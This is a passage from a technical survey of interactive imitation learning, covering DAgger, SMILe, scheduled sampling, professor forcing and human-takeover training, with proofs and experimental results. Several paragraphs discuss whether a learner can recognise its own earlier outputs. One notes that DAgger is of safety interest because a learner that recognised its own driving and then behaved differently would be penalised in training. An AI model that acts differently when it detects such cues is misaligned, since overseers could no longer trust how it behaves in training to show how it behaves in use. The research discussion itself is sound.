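For a single action, it is puzzling that a model would make a mistake it can recognise. If the learner could calculate r for every available action, it could multiply its own probability for each action by r and get exactly the demonstrator's policy. A mistake with a 1% chance would fall to the human rate of 0.01%. So if a learner's probabilities match the demonstrator's after every prefix, no single action shows which of them acted. If the demonstrator also has no hidden knowledge, whole runs by the two are equally probable, and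 hindsight doesn't help either.

Such a learner can still be wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that even under ideal conditions, models that predict text well should produce some false statements. A model that hasn't learned a person's birthday has to spread its probability over many dates and will usually write a wrong one. It can't recognise or correct the error, because it would assign the right date no higher probability. Only an observer who knows the birthday can use the error as evidence of who wrote the date.

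Feedback from the environment can reveal who acted. Suppose a language agent guesses a file's name and gets an error because no such file exists. A demonstrator who knew the project would have typed the right name, so the error suggests that the learner wrote the command. Improving the learner's next-action probabilities cannot remove this evidence, because the learner lacked the demonstrator's knowledge when it acted.

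Cao and Vempala prove that ordinary training already removes some mistakes that show only over several tokens. If a detector examines k tokens at a time, its advantage α is the rate at which it flags the model's continuations minus the rate at which it flags real ones. Making the flagged continuations less probable lowers the model's average loss per token by at least α²/(4k). So if a slightly larger model could not achieve a noticeably lower loss, no sufficiently small detector has a large advantage, and training does not have to find the detector for this to hold.

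This guarantee is limited in three ways. With α = 0.1 and k = 10, the improvement may be as small as 0.00025 nats per token, which real training could easily miss. The guarantee also requires the detector to be small compared with the model, whereas a learner can use its full capacity to check its own work. Finally, correcting wrong factors may take much more compute than detecting them, because it may require a calculation over every possible continuation of k tokens, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with k.

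The theorem also compares continuations of prefixes drawn from real documents. When the learner continues its own text, the prefix may already contain the mistake that reveals who wrote it, and the theorem does not rule out that the learner recognises that mistake.

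## DAgger, where the learner acts and the demonstrator labels

DAgger collects the demonstrator's actions for the situations that the learner reaches by itself, which cloning does not do. Ross and Bagnell had already proposed two methods with the same aim, forward training and SMILe, and the drawbacks of those methods explain much of DAgger's design.

### Forward training and SMILe

Forward training fits a separate policy for each step of the run. The first policy learns from the demonstrator's action at step 1. To train the second, engineers let the first policy take one step, and then, in Bagnell's account, the demonstrator takes over. The demonstrator's action at step 2 becomes the training target. For the kth policy, the earlier policies act for the first k − 1 steps before the demonstrator takes over. Each policy therefore trains on the same mix of situations it will meet in use, including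 those caused by earlier policies' mistakes.

Ross and colleagues show why this stops errors from compounding. Start with a run in which the demonstrator takes all T steps, then give the learner the first step, then the first two, and so on until it has the whole run. Each extra step raises the expected cost by at most u times the chance that the learner's choice there differs from the demonstrator's. As before, u is the most that one wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes every later step. Adding up the T increases gives

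J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

In this bound, ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, whereas the ε in cloning's T²ε bound is measured on the demonstrator's runs. The argument works for any policy, so it applies to DAgger too.

Forward training is impractical for long tasks. A drive of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies, trained in order, and engineers cannot stop training early because the later steps would have no policy.

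SMILe (stochastic mixing iterative learning) uses the same mixture of policies at every step, choosing at random which one acts. At first the demonstrator takes every action. In round n, engineers run the current mixture and train a new policy to copy the demonstrator in the situations that come up. They then move a probability of α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ from the demonstrator to the new policy, which leaves the demonstrator with (1 − α)ⁿ. When training ends, they remove the demonstrator and scale up the other probabilities so that they sum to 1.

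The guarantee for SMILe requires α of order 1/T² and a number of rounds of order T² log T, which is about 46,000 rounds for T = 100 steps, ignoring constants. The final mixture also includes every early policy. With α = 0.1 and 20 rounds, the first policy, trained only on the demonstrator's own runs, chooses about 11% of the actions, and the newest chooses about 1.5%.

### The algorithm line by line

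DAgger keeps SMILe's gradual handover during data collection but ends with a single ordinary policy:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, form the mixed policy πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ.
3. Run πᵢ for T steps, once or several times.
4. For every situation s in those runs, add the pair (s, π*(s)) to D.
5. Train π̂ᵢ₊₁ on the whole of D.
6. After N rounds, return the policy that does best in validation.

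The plus sign in line 2 means a random choice between two actions, made independently at each step. The car executes the demonstrator's action with probability βᵢ and the learner's otherwise. Averaging the two steering angles would be shared control. In line 4, the demonstrator labels every situation, regardless of whose action the car then executes.

Engineers usually set β₁ to 1, so the first round is behavioural cloning and the choice of π̂₁ doesn't matter. After that, β can shrink by a constant factor p each round, so that βᵢ = pⁱ⁻¹, or it can drop straight to 0. Ross and colleagues report that the immediate drop often works best. The case for a slower decline is that early policies make many mistakes and can fill the dataset with situations a better policy would never reach.

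Pooling the data in line 5 keeps the learner from forgetting what it learned in earlier rounds. The algorithm includes line 6 because the theory guarantees only that some policy in the series is good, and that policy may not be the last one. Bagnell notes that the last one is usually good enough in practice.

### What the guarantee says

DAgger's guarantee comes from online learning, the study of learners that must commit to a choice before they see how it will be scored. In round i the learner commits to π̂ᵢ, and the score is its average loss ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) over the situations in that round's runs. Its regret is the gap between its average score and that of the best single policy in hindsight:

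regret = (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) − min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π)

A method is no-regret if its regret shrinks to zero over the rounds. Retraining on the pooled data is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward like a bowl as the policy's parameters change. The bowl has one lowest point, and each new round of data moves that point less as the dataset grows.

The second term, ε_N, is the error of the best single policy on all the data. The learner's average loss is ε_N plus the regret, and at least one of its policies does no worse than this average. If β is 0, the situations in round i are the ones π̂ᵢ reaches when it acts alone, so the policy that does no worse than the average does so in the situations it will face on its own.

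If β is above 0, the demonstrator's actions change which situations come up. The learner acts at every step of a T-step run with probability (1 − β)ᵀ, which is at least 1 − Tβ, so the mixed runs resemble the learner's own only once β is below about 1/T. For 100-step runs, β falls below this level in round 8 if it halves each round, and in round 45 if it falls by a tenth each round.

Ross and colleagues conclude that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, with unlimited runs in each, one of the policies satisfies

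J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

where O(1) is a constant that does not grow with T. With only a few runs per round, the proof needs a number of rounds of order u²T². Suppose T = 100 and u = 2, and the learner's own situations are hard enough that ε_N is 0.05. The bound is then 10 plus the constant, against 100 in the earlier cloning example, where the error rate was only 0.01.

The guarantee does not ensure that ε_N will be small. According to Bagnell, either the prediction problem becomes too hard for the learner, or one of its policies matches the teacher well. The proof also doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses aren't strongly convex, though Bagnell thinks the evidence shows that the method works well beyond the cases with proofs.

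A more basic objection is that a learner can have low regret and still drive badly. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, describe a race in which the road forks into a paved route and a muddy track. A learner that starts with a poor policy may take the track. The demonstrator marks that turn as wrong, but the learner may then choose as the demonstrator would at every step in the mud, and so lose the race after a single error.

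Laskey and colleagues prove this for a constructed problem in which cloning finds the best available policy given enough data, while DAgger can settle permanently on a worse one. The probability that DAgger does so is at least of order e⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of initial demonstrations, so this lower bound is tiny after a handful of demonstrations. The example allows only two policies, "always go left" and "always go right". In a simulation with a less extreme restriction, a robot had to reach a target using a single linear rule, and it became four times as heavy in one region. The demonstrator never entered that region, and cloning matched the demonstrator's performance. DAgger's early policies entered it, and the learner never found one rule that fitted the labels from both inside and outside the region. In both examples, the learner's policies are too simple for the situations DAgger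 adds to the data.

### Racing, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in 2011 on two video games and a reading task, with linear models throughout.

In the racing game Bagnell describes, the track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the steering labels, and the model set the steering five times a second from the colours of a 25 × 19-pixel image. Each of 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Extra laps did not help the cloned policy because good laps look much alike. DAgger's policy, trained with β at 0 after the first round, had almost stopped falling after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. SMILe's policy, with α = 0.1, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds, which Ross and colleagues attribute partly to its random selection sometimes picking a bad action.

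In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner received a grid of features around Mario and a record of the last six actions, and chose which of four buttons to press. Each round added 5,000 labelled steps. The score was the average distance covered in a stage about 4,250 units long. Cloned policies often got stuck against an obstacle, because the planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its demonstrations never included getting free.

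DAgger reached a score of 2,980 when β dropped to 0 at once and 3,030 when β halved each round. The difference is small, but Ross and colleagues plausibly attribute it to the planner's occasional actions, which freed Mario from places where the learner would have been stuck for the rest of the run and so made the data more varied. When β fell by only a tenth each round, learning was much slower and the score was still rising after 20 rounds.

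The handwriting task had about 6,600 words, split into images of single letters. A model that read each letter separately got 82% right. Training it with the correct previous letter as an extra input raised this to 83.6%. DAgger instead trained the model on its own earlier predictions, with the correct letter still as the target, and reached 85.5%. SEARN, an older method for predicting sequences, did about as well. The gain is modest, as expected when the learner's past actions affect only one part of its input.

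The linear models may have exaggerated DAgger's advantage. Laskey and colleagues compared DAgger with cloning on 100 random grid worlds, using a program as a perfect demonstrator. DAgger was clearly better with a linear model. The two methods learned equally fast with deep decision trees, which could represent the demonstrator's policy, even when 30% of the labels were random. This agrees with the theory that interaction helps most when the learner cannot copy the demonstrator exactly.

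### Labelling one state at a time

Li and Zhang's Stagger method collects one label per run, which reduces the demonstrator's work when mistakes are easy to repair. But as with every method that puts an untrained learner in control, the learner may fail long before it reaches the situations where a label would help.

Li and Zhang illustrate this with a cliffside road on which any wrong action sends the car over the edge. Occasionally the car slips onto a safe slope, and from there a wrong action takes it to a rest area, where it stays until it finds the right way out. The demonstrator never visits the rest area, so a cloned learner that ends up there is stuck for the rest of the run. Stagger's learner instead keeps falling off the cliff, so it collects labels for the road very slowly.

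Li and Zhang's remedy, Warm-Stagger, first discards every candidate policy that disagrees with a set of ordinary demonstrations, then runs Stagger on the rest. The learner picks up how to follow the road from the demonstrations and needs only a few labels to learn the way out of the rest area. For a problem of this kind with S situations and runs of T steps, Li and Zhang prove that cloning can still fail badly with on the order of S demonstrations, as can Stagger with on the order of TS labels. Warm-Stagger matches the demonstrator with about S/T demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors, and a fixed number of labels.

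They designed that problem to favour the combination, so the results on standard simulated robots are a better test. When a label cost twice as much as a demonstrated step, Warm-Stagger with a suitable split of the budget did better than either method alone across four robots. This result depends on the split, and an engineer would not know the best one in advance. The proofs also assume a finite set of actions and a deterministic demonstrator that the learner can represent, whereas these robots have continuous actions.

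In Stagger, the learner takes every step of a run and the demonstrator only provides a label, so no run mixes their actions. The same is true of DAgger when β drops to 0 after the first round.

### Whose steps and whose targets

When β declines more slowly, most early runs contain steps by both the demonstrator and the learner. The table shows the expected shares for runs of 50 steps when β halves each round.

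| Round | β | Demonstrator takes every step | Learner takes every step | Both take steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.06 | under 0.1% | 4% | 96% |
| 8 | 0.008 | under 0.1% | 68% | 32% |
| 10 | 0.002 | under 0.1% | 91% | 9% |

Even at β = 0.9, the demonstrator takes all 50 steps in only 0.5% of runs (0.9⁵⁰). Averaged over the 50 steps, about 80% of the prefixes contain at least one learner action.

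Many of those actions cannot be told apart from the demonstrator's. If the learner agrees with the demonstrator 90% of the time, the car does something the demonstrator would not have done on only 1% of steps, and about 60% of runs contain no such step. In the other 40%, the prefix may reveal that the learner acted. For example, Mario's record of the last six actions could show a jump that the planner would never have made.

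The training target is always the demonstrator's action. Whether the learner has just drifted to the verge or the person has just held the middle of the lane, DAgger trains the learner to do what the person would do next. If the learner has all the information the demonstrator uses, knowing who took the earlier steps would not help it predict the target. DAgger is of interest as a safety measure because a learner that recognised its own driving and began to behave differently would get a higher training loss. In cloning it would not, because no training example follows the learner's own steps.

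Knowing who took each action helps when the demonstrator has information that the learner lacks, as when a person brakes for a child whom the sensors missed. Without labels showing who acted, the learner has to average over the two possible drivers, and the right average depends on β, the probability that the demonstrator acts. Once β is 0, every past action in the new data is the learner's own, as it will be in deployment, although the pooled dataset still contains the earlier rounds.

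A dataset may not record who acted at each step. The software library `imitation`, for example, always saves the demonstrator's action but not the result of the coin toss. A saved run can therefore pair "steer left" with a next observation from further to the right, because the learner was steering. Someone who mistook the file for an ordinary demonstration would misjudge how the car responds to its wheel. The files are sorted into folders by round, so an engineer who knows the schedule can work out β, but not who took a given step. By default, β falls in equal stages from 1 in the first round to 0 in the sixteenth, so unless the runs are very short, most rounds before the last few produce runs in which both the learner and the demonstrator act.

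### Labelling without steering

DAgger assumes that the labels match what the demonstrator would do if in control, but people may label differently when their steering has no effect. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) met this problem in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, where they used DAgger to teach a small drone to dodge trees. After the first round, the drone followed its own policy while a pilot watched its camera feed and moved a joystick that only recorded commands. The pilot could easily tell whether to go left or right but, with no response from the drone, often turned much too far. The labels also came late, because the pilot had to react to the drone's moves instead of carrying out a plan.

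The team overlaid the video with a line that slid sideways to show roughly where the pilot's command would have taken the drone. They also let the pilot label recordings at a third of normal speed. To prevent crashes, the pilot could take over or force a landing, so the dataset didn't include what would have happened without the intervention. DAgger's guarantee still holds if the learner can find a policy that stays within the region where the pilot lets it fly. After three rounds in dense forest, the drone flew about 40 metres between failures, compared with about 80 for the pilot. Many of its failures came from the camera's narrow view or from branches that were hard to see, and better labels would not have fixed these.

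Mixing in the human's actions does not solve the feedback problem. Kelly and colleagues point out that when β is above 0, control switches back and forth between the person and the model, which feels to the person like a delay in the controls and can lead to overcorrection. A higher β gives the person more control but brings the method closer to behavioral cloning. Mixing is impossible when the person labels a slow-motion replay, because the run is already over.

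Laskey and colleagues measured the effect with ten students, who taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then 40 more demonstrations in one condition and 40 sets of corrections to the robot's own runs in the other. Students made the corrections while watching half-speed video with an overlay that showed the size of the command. Policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained with corrections about 40%.

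The robot's own runs also led to situations that were harder to learn, so the gap could come from either the labels or the situations. To isolate the labels, a follow-up test had five of the students control the arm directly, then try to reproduce their own commands through the labelling screen. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for forward and backward movement. The situations were the same both times, so their difficulty cannot explain the mismatch. This was a small study of one interface, but it shows that a demonstrator's labels can poorly match the commands they give when controlling the robot directly.

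Later work has tried to repair the labels or avoid the need for them. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021) presents a method that infers each demonstrator's style to learn better from flawed corrections. A program can also replace the person. *Interactive Imitation Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of an off-road car that Pan and colleagues built in 2018. During training, a planner used expensive sensors on the car to label each moment with steering and throttle commands. The learner had to choose the same commands using cheap on-board sensors. The planner doesn't need physical feedback from the car, but it uses information that the learner lacks. When the demonstrator must be a person, Kelly and colleagues prefer to give that person full control.

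## Scheduled sampling, where the model reads its own tokens

DAgger needs a demonstrator who can respond to any situation the learner reaches. A text corpus has no such demonstrator, because its writers are not available to continue the model's sentences. Scheduled sampling therefore adopts only half of DAgger's design, putting the model's own tokens in the prefix during training but keeping the next token of the recorded text as the target at each position.

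### From teacher forcing to a coin toss

Teacher forcing, which goes back to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser, is behavioural cloning applied to text. During training, the model predicts each token from the true tokens before it. If it predicts "dog" where the text has "cat", the training program counts the error and then gives the model "cat" to read. When it generates text after training, the model has to continue from "dog".

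At each position, Bengio and colleagues give the model the true previous token with probability ε and its own prediction with probability 1 − ε. This ε is the counterpart of DAgger's β, not the error rate ε from the earlier bounds. The prediction can be sampled from the model's predicted probabilities or can be the most likely token.

An untrained model's guesses are close to random, so ε usually starts high and then falls. Bengio and colleagues suggest three schedules, where i counts training steps and k and c are constants:

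- Linear: ε = max(ε_min, k − ci)
- Exponential: ε = kⁱ, with k below 1
- Inverse sigmoid: ε = k / (k + e^(i/k)), with k at least 1

The inverse sigmoid stays high for a while and then drops quickly. With k = 1,000, ε is still 0.87 after 5,000 steps, but it falls to 0.5 by about step 6,900 and to 0.11 by step 9,000.

### Captions, parse trees and speech

Bengio and colleagues tested the method in 2015 on small recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a running summary of what they have read, called the hidden state. The networks wrote captions for photographs, turned sentences into grammatical trees, and labelled the sounds in short slices of recorded speech.

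| Task and measure | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | Own tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions: BLEU-4, overlap with human captions (higher is better) | 28.8 | 30.6 | 11.2 |
| Parsing: F1, agreement with the correct tree (higher is better) | 86.54 | 88.08 | Often not valid trees |
| Speech: error when reading its own labels (lower is better) | 46.0% | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Speech: error when reading the true labels (lower is better) | 15.0% | 34.3% | 34.6% |

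The team's entry, which used scheduled sampling, came first in the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge. Practice with the model's own mistakes may not explain the whole gain from scheduled sampling, because the caption score still rose to 29.2 when the replacement tokens were random words instead of the model's guesses.

In the speech experiments, scheduled sampling cut the error when the model read its own labels but more than doubled it when the model read the true ones. The same label often applies to several slices in a row, so a teacher-forced model can do well by relying on the previous label and neglecting the sound, much like the copycat policies described earlier. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the model trained only on its own labels learned to use the sound and effectively ignored the labels.

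### When the target does not follow the prefix

*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) showed that this neglect of the prefix follows from the training objective. Suppose a language has only two strings, AA and BB, which are equally likely, and the model has no other input, such as a photograph, to indicate which string comes next.

Suppose the recorded string is BB. The model may draw an A for the first position and read that A, but its target for the second position is still B. So when the A comes from the record, the next letter is always A, but when the model drew it, the target is A only half the time. Once the model has learned that the first letter is equally often A or B, a fraction ε of the A's it reads come from the record. The best prediction under this objective is therefore

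probability of A after A = ε + (1 − ε)/2

The correct probability is 1. The model also produces strings that do not exist in the language:

| ε | Probability of A after A | Share of generated strings that are AB or BA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

More data or a larger network would not help, because these are the best possible predictions under the objective. Statisticians call such a method inconsistent. As ε approaches 0, the model learns only how common each letter is at each position. Huszár notes that it only needs to count positions to do this.

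More generally, his formula implies that for two-token texts, the trained model mixes the correct prediction for the token it has read with a prediction that ignores that token. The weight on the correct prediction is the probability that the token came from the record. If ε is 0.5 and the model is 100 times as likely as the human authors to write a certain first token, that weight is about 1%. The objective thus rewards the model for inferring who wrote the prefix and disregarding tokens it probably wrote itself.

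DAgger avoids the problem because its demonstrator responds to the actual prefix. A demonstrator who knew the language would follow any A with another A, even if the model generated the first one, so the model would learn the correct probability of 1.

For some tasks, a program can adjust the target without a human. *Optimal Completion Distillation for Sequence Learning* (Sabour, Chan and Norouzi, 2018) did this for speech recognition. In one example, the correct transcript begins "as he talks" and the model has written "as e". The next character could be "h", "e" or a space, since each allows the model to finish with only one error in total. The method trains the model to give these three characters equal probability. Scheduled sampling would always use the fifth character of the transcript as the target, and after a dropped letter its later targets would all be off by one position.

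Sabour and colleagues trained two recognisers entirely on their own prefixes. The recogniser with adjusted targets got 3.1% of characters wrong, compared with 12.1% for the one with fixed targets. Much of that gap may reflect how hard it is to start from scratch with fixed targets. When they took a model already trained with scheduled sampling and switched it to reading only its own characters, its error rate rose only from 3.6% to 3.8%. Ordinary teacher forcing also gave an error rate of 3.6%.

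This repair relies on the recording to determine the right transcript. It would fail on AA and BB because it measures errors against one recorded string. If that string is AA and the model has written B, writing A next gives the fewest errors, although the language requires B.

### Adding a provenance label

Suppose engineers label each token in the AA/BB example as coming from the record or from the model. The model can now separate the two cases it previously had to average. It predicts A with certainty after a recorded A, and gives A and B equal probability after its own A.

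In use, the model reads only its own tokens, so half of its strings are invalid for any training value of ε below 1. Without the label, a quarter were invalid at ε = 0.5. The label improves predictions during training but makes the model worse in use.

At deployment, engineers could label the model's own tokens as recorded ones. The model would then write only AA and BB, but teacher forcing alone would have taught it that. With DAgger's targets, the label would do no harm, because the correct token after A is the same under either label. In longer texts, mistakes or habits of style could identify the model's tokens even if nobody labeled them.

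### Do trained models neglect the prefix?

Korakakis and Vlachos (2021), in *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested Huszár's prediction on translation models. They traced each predicted word back through the network to measure the relative contributions of the source sentence and the prefix. As translations grew longer, models trained with scheduled sampling relied on the prefix less than teacher-forced models did.

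They also compared how well models translated when reading their own words and when reading a correct human translation. The German–English results for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, were as follows:

| Training | BLEU when reading its own words | BLEU when reading the human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 34.08 | 35.96 |
| Scheduled sampling | 34.65 | 29.84 |

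The teacher-forced model did better with a correct prefix than with its own words, but the model trained with scheduled sampling did worse. The same reversal appeared in Vietnamese–English translation and in recurrent networks. Korakakis and Vlachos describe it as forgetting. They reduced it by penalising changes to the weights that matter most for reading true prefixes, which raised the German–English score to 35.19 when the model read its own words.

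They disagree with Huszár that neglecting the prefix is bad. They argue that a translation model's own prefix may contain errors, whereas the source sentence stays correct, so it makes sense to rely more on the source. This argument is good for translation, captioning and speech, where the input largely determines the output, but much weaker for open-ended writing, where most of the information about what should come next is in the prefix. Huszár speculated that an inconsistent method had won a captioning contest because training had stopped before the model reached the objective's optimum.

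### Professor forcing

Another way to prepare a model for its own prefixes is to make it process them the same way as true ones. *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal et al., 2016) does this with a second network, a discriminator, which estimates whether a recurrent network was reading true tokens or its own. The discriminator's input is the recurrent network's hidden states over a whole sequence and, in some versions, its outputs too.

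The generating network is trained both to predict recorded text from true prefixes, as in teacher forcing, and to fool the discriminator when it runs on its own prefixes. Lamb and colleagues stop training the discriminator when its accuracy exceeds 99%. They use its signal to train the generator only when its accuracy is above 75%, because the signal from a poor discriminator is misleading.

This approach avoids Huszár's objection because it never pairs a self-generated prefix with a recorded next token. In the AA/BB example, a model that always repeats the first letter meets both goals, because it predicts the record perfectly and behaves the same way in both modes.

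Professor forcing showed its clearest benefits on long outputs. Lamb and colleagues trained handwriting models on sequences of 50 pen movements, enough for a few letters, and then had them generate 1,000. Volunteers preferred the professor forcing samples in 77% of comparisons. Volunteers also rated its synthetic chanting 2.20 out of 3, against 1.30 for teacher forcing. For text generated one character at a time, professor forcing improved prediction only from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character, and training took three times as long. It made no difference to word-level text or to speech models trained on sequences shorter than 100 steps.

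It also reduced, but did not remove, the internal evidence of who wrote the prefix. On a two-dimensional map of the chanting model's hidden states, the centres of the two groups were 40% closer together than under teacher forcing. Distances on such maps are only a rough guide, and even if a discriminator fails to tell the groups apart, that doesn't prove a stronger one would fail too.

### Two passes for transformers

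Scheduled sampling adds little overhead in a recurrent network, which processes tokens one at a time anyway. A transformer under teacher forcing processes every position in parallel, but it can't do this if it has to generate each token before reading the next.

*Scheduled Sampling for Transformers* (Mihaylova and Martins, 2019) adapts scheduled sampling by running the same network twice. In the first pass, the model reads the true text and predicts every token in parallel. The training program then replaces some true tokens with these predictions, and the model reads the mixture in the second pass. The loss compares the second pass's predictions with the true text. This only approximates the original method, because the model predicts every replacement from a true prefix, whereas in the original the prefix may already contain the model's own tokens.

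The results were close to those of teacher forcing. The best German–English variant scored 29.58 BLEU against teacher forcing's 29.62, and the best Japanese–English variant scored 20.87 against 19.46. Replacing tokens with the model's most likely word scored far lower, at 20.57 and 15.13. The better variants replaced a token with a weighted average of the vectors for several candidate words.

These averages could accidentally label which tokens the model produced, since a true token always has the vector of a single word. The model might then learn to treat averages differently from single words. That would give it little practice for use, when the tokens it produces are also read back as single words. Mihaylova and Martins did not test this, but it would fit the small effect on German–English translation.

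*Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) repeats the prediction and mixing steps, so that later replacements depend on earlier ones. Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues prove that if every token is replaced and there are at least as many passes as tokens, the final prefix has the same distribution as text the model generates normally.

One round was enough to be useful. On a dialogue task, their version completed 35 training steps per second, compared with 0.13 for the original method and 47 for teacher forcing. Replacing half the tokens raised the average BLEU score from 14.11 to 14.55, but replacing all of them lowered it to 5.63. The benefit also shrank or disappeared with a larger model. On a summarisation task, a small model's score improved by nearly two points when it always chose the likeliest next word, but a large model's score fell from 30.98 to 30.35 with a more thorough search.

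Later variants changed how often each token is replaced. *Scheduled Sampling Based on Decoding Steps for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) bases the probability on the token's position in the sentence, and *Confidence-Aware Scheduled Sampling for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) bases it on the model's confidence. In both, the target stays the same even when the prefix has been altered.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

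Researchers still use scheduled sampling, mostly for specialised models. *Predicting Through Generation* (2025) uses it when fine-tuning language models, and reports that a transition over 1,000 training steps worked best on arithmetic word problems. With 50 or 100 steps the predictions were unstable, and with 7,000 the model still depended too much on true tokens.

*AURAL* (2026) uses two passes in a speech language model that produces internal representations before it answers. The model reads the correct representations in the first pass and its own in the second. The weight on the second pass's loss rises from 0 to 1 over 500 updates. The first pass's loss keeps its full weight, which should help prevent the forgetting that Korakakis and Vlachos found.

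*Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) also applies the method to physical simulation, training a fast substitute for a slow accident simulator. The model reads the last few states of the reactor. With a probability that rises to 0.5, its own prediction replaces the continuous measurements in the latest state, while the target remains the true next state. Keeping the true target is less of a problem here than in the AA/BB example because the earlier states are still correct and give the model evidence for correcting the latest one.

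The problem is harder for video generators because a scene can continue in many ways. In Self Forcing, a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues, the model generates a whole video from its own earlier frames. Training then uses two other models, one of real videos and one of the generator's current output, to make the generated videos more like real ones, as *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) explains. Huszár's objection does not apply because the method does not use a recorded next frame as the target.

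*End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the extra models by adding simulated versions of the generator's errors to real earlier frames. The altered frames still come from the recorded scene, so the recorded next frame remains a sensible target. *SOAR* (2026) is closer to DAgger because it trains diffusion models on flawed states from their own runs, with an explicit correction as the target for each.

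*Trajectory Forcing* (2026) cites earlier findings that generated videos still blur and shift in colour even when the model trains on the same kind of prefixes it meets in use. Exposure bias therefore cannot be the only cause of these faults.

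## Human takeovers and what their timing reveals

In a takeover scheme, a person decides when to take control, whereas DAgger and scheduled sampling choose at random who acts. The timing of a takeover is therefore evidence about the situation. Engineers can use this evidence in training, and a method that ignores it may teach the learner the wrong behavior.

### Who decides when to switch

Kelly and colleagues designed HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), in which the learner drives a car until a person judges that the car has entered an unsafe state. The person then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. HG-DAgger adds only the person's steps to the dataset and retrains the learner on the whole dataset before the next round.

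The learner first trained on 10,000 steps of ordinary human driving. Five more rounds each added 2,000 human steps, except the last, which added fewer because the learner needed so little help. In tests on the real car, the cloned policy left the road six times and hit one simulated obstacle. DAgger's policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and HG-DAgger's did neither. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they did too little test driving to draw firm conclusions. They also warn that the method does not suit tasks where a person cannot spot danger and react quickly.

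The switch to human control can also be automatic. In EnsembleDAgger, an earlier method that Kelly and colleagues build on, the learner is a group of neural networks, and it may act only while their outputs roughly agree. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) switches control based on estimates of novelty and risk, and *ARMADA* (2025) detects failures automatically so that people can supervise several robots at once.

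Such triggers reduce the need for a person to watch constantly. But Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) object in *Expert Intervention Learning* that sporadic demands for control burden people, who are sensitive to timing, and can make the system unstable. They prefer to let the person start the takeover. Switching control at random, as DAgger does with a coin toss, requires no judgement from the person or the model.

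### What a takeover reveals

Suppose 10% of the learner's steps are near failure, and the person takes over at 40% of those steps and 1% of the others. Out of 1,000 steps, the 100 near failure lead to 40 takeovers and the other 900 lead to 9. So about 82% of takeovers (40 of 49) begin near failure, although only 10% of steps are near failure.

A single step without a takeover is much weaker evidence. Of the 951 such steps, 60 are near failure, so observing one lowers the probability of near failure only from 10% to 6.3%. But if the car's condition stays the same for five steps and the person decides independently at each one, five steps without a takeover lower the probability to 0.9%. A distracted driver's decisions are not independent, because someone who misses the danger once will probably miss it again a moment later.

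In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) studied robot tasks with bottlenecks, stages that need a precise series of movements, such as fitting a pod into a coffee machine. They observe that people tend to take over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and hand back control once it is through. A takeover therefore marks a difficult state, and the return of control marks a state where the person expects the robot to cope.

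The timing affects even a learner whose input does not show the switch, because it determines which situations come with human targets.

Kelly and colleagues tested whether takeovers can help identify dangerous situations. They recorded the learner's "doubt", a measure of how much its networks disagreed, each time the person took over. They averaged the last quarter of these values to set a threshold, because the later takeovers involved policies closer to the final one. When they started the trained learner in simulated situations above the threshold, it had 12 times as many collisions per metre and left the road 20 times as often as when they started it below the threshold. Doubt probably predicts some danger without takeovers, but the takeovers supplied a useful cut-off.

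Takeovers are also predictable. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2020 navigation system by Kahn and colleagues that learned to predict where a user would halt the robot and then avoided those places.

People take time to react, so the mistake usually comes before the recorded switch to human control. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) observed that their operator reacted after an average of 2 seconds, or about 15 robot actions. With that delay, a takeover at step 100 would suggest a mistake that began around step 85. The timing of a takeover is therefore imprecise but still useful evidence, because an engineer who knows the usual delay can look back by that amount.

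### What the learner may learn by mistake

HG-DAgger's later rounds contain little except human takeovers to prevent failure. In the example above, 82% of the human segments begin near failure, so the learner trains on many sharp corrections and little calm driving. In Spencer and colleagues' comparison on a one-tenth-scale car learning to take a sharp corner, HG-DAgger's policy learned to avoid collisions but weaved jerkily. Its jerkiness score, which measures how much the steering angle keeps changing, was 0.0217, compared with 0.0114 for the human driver.

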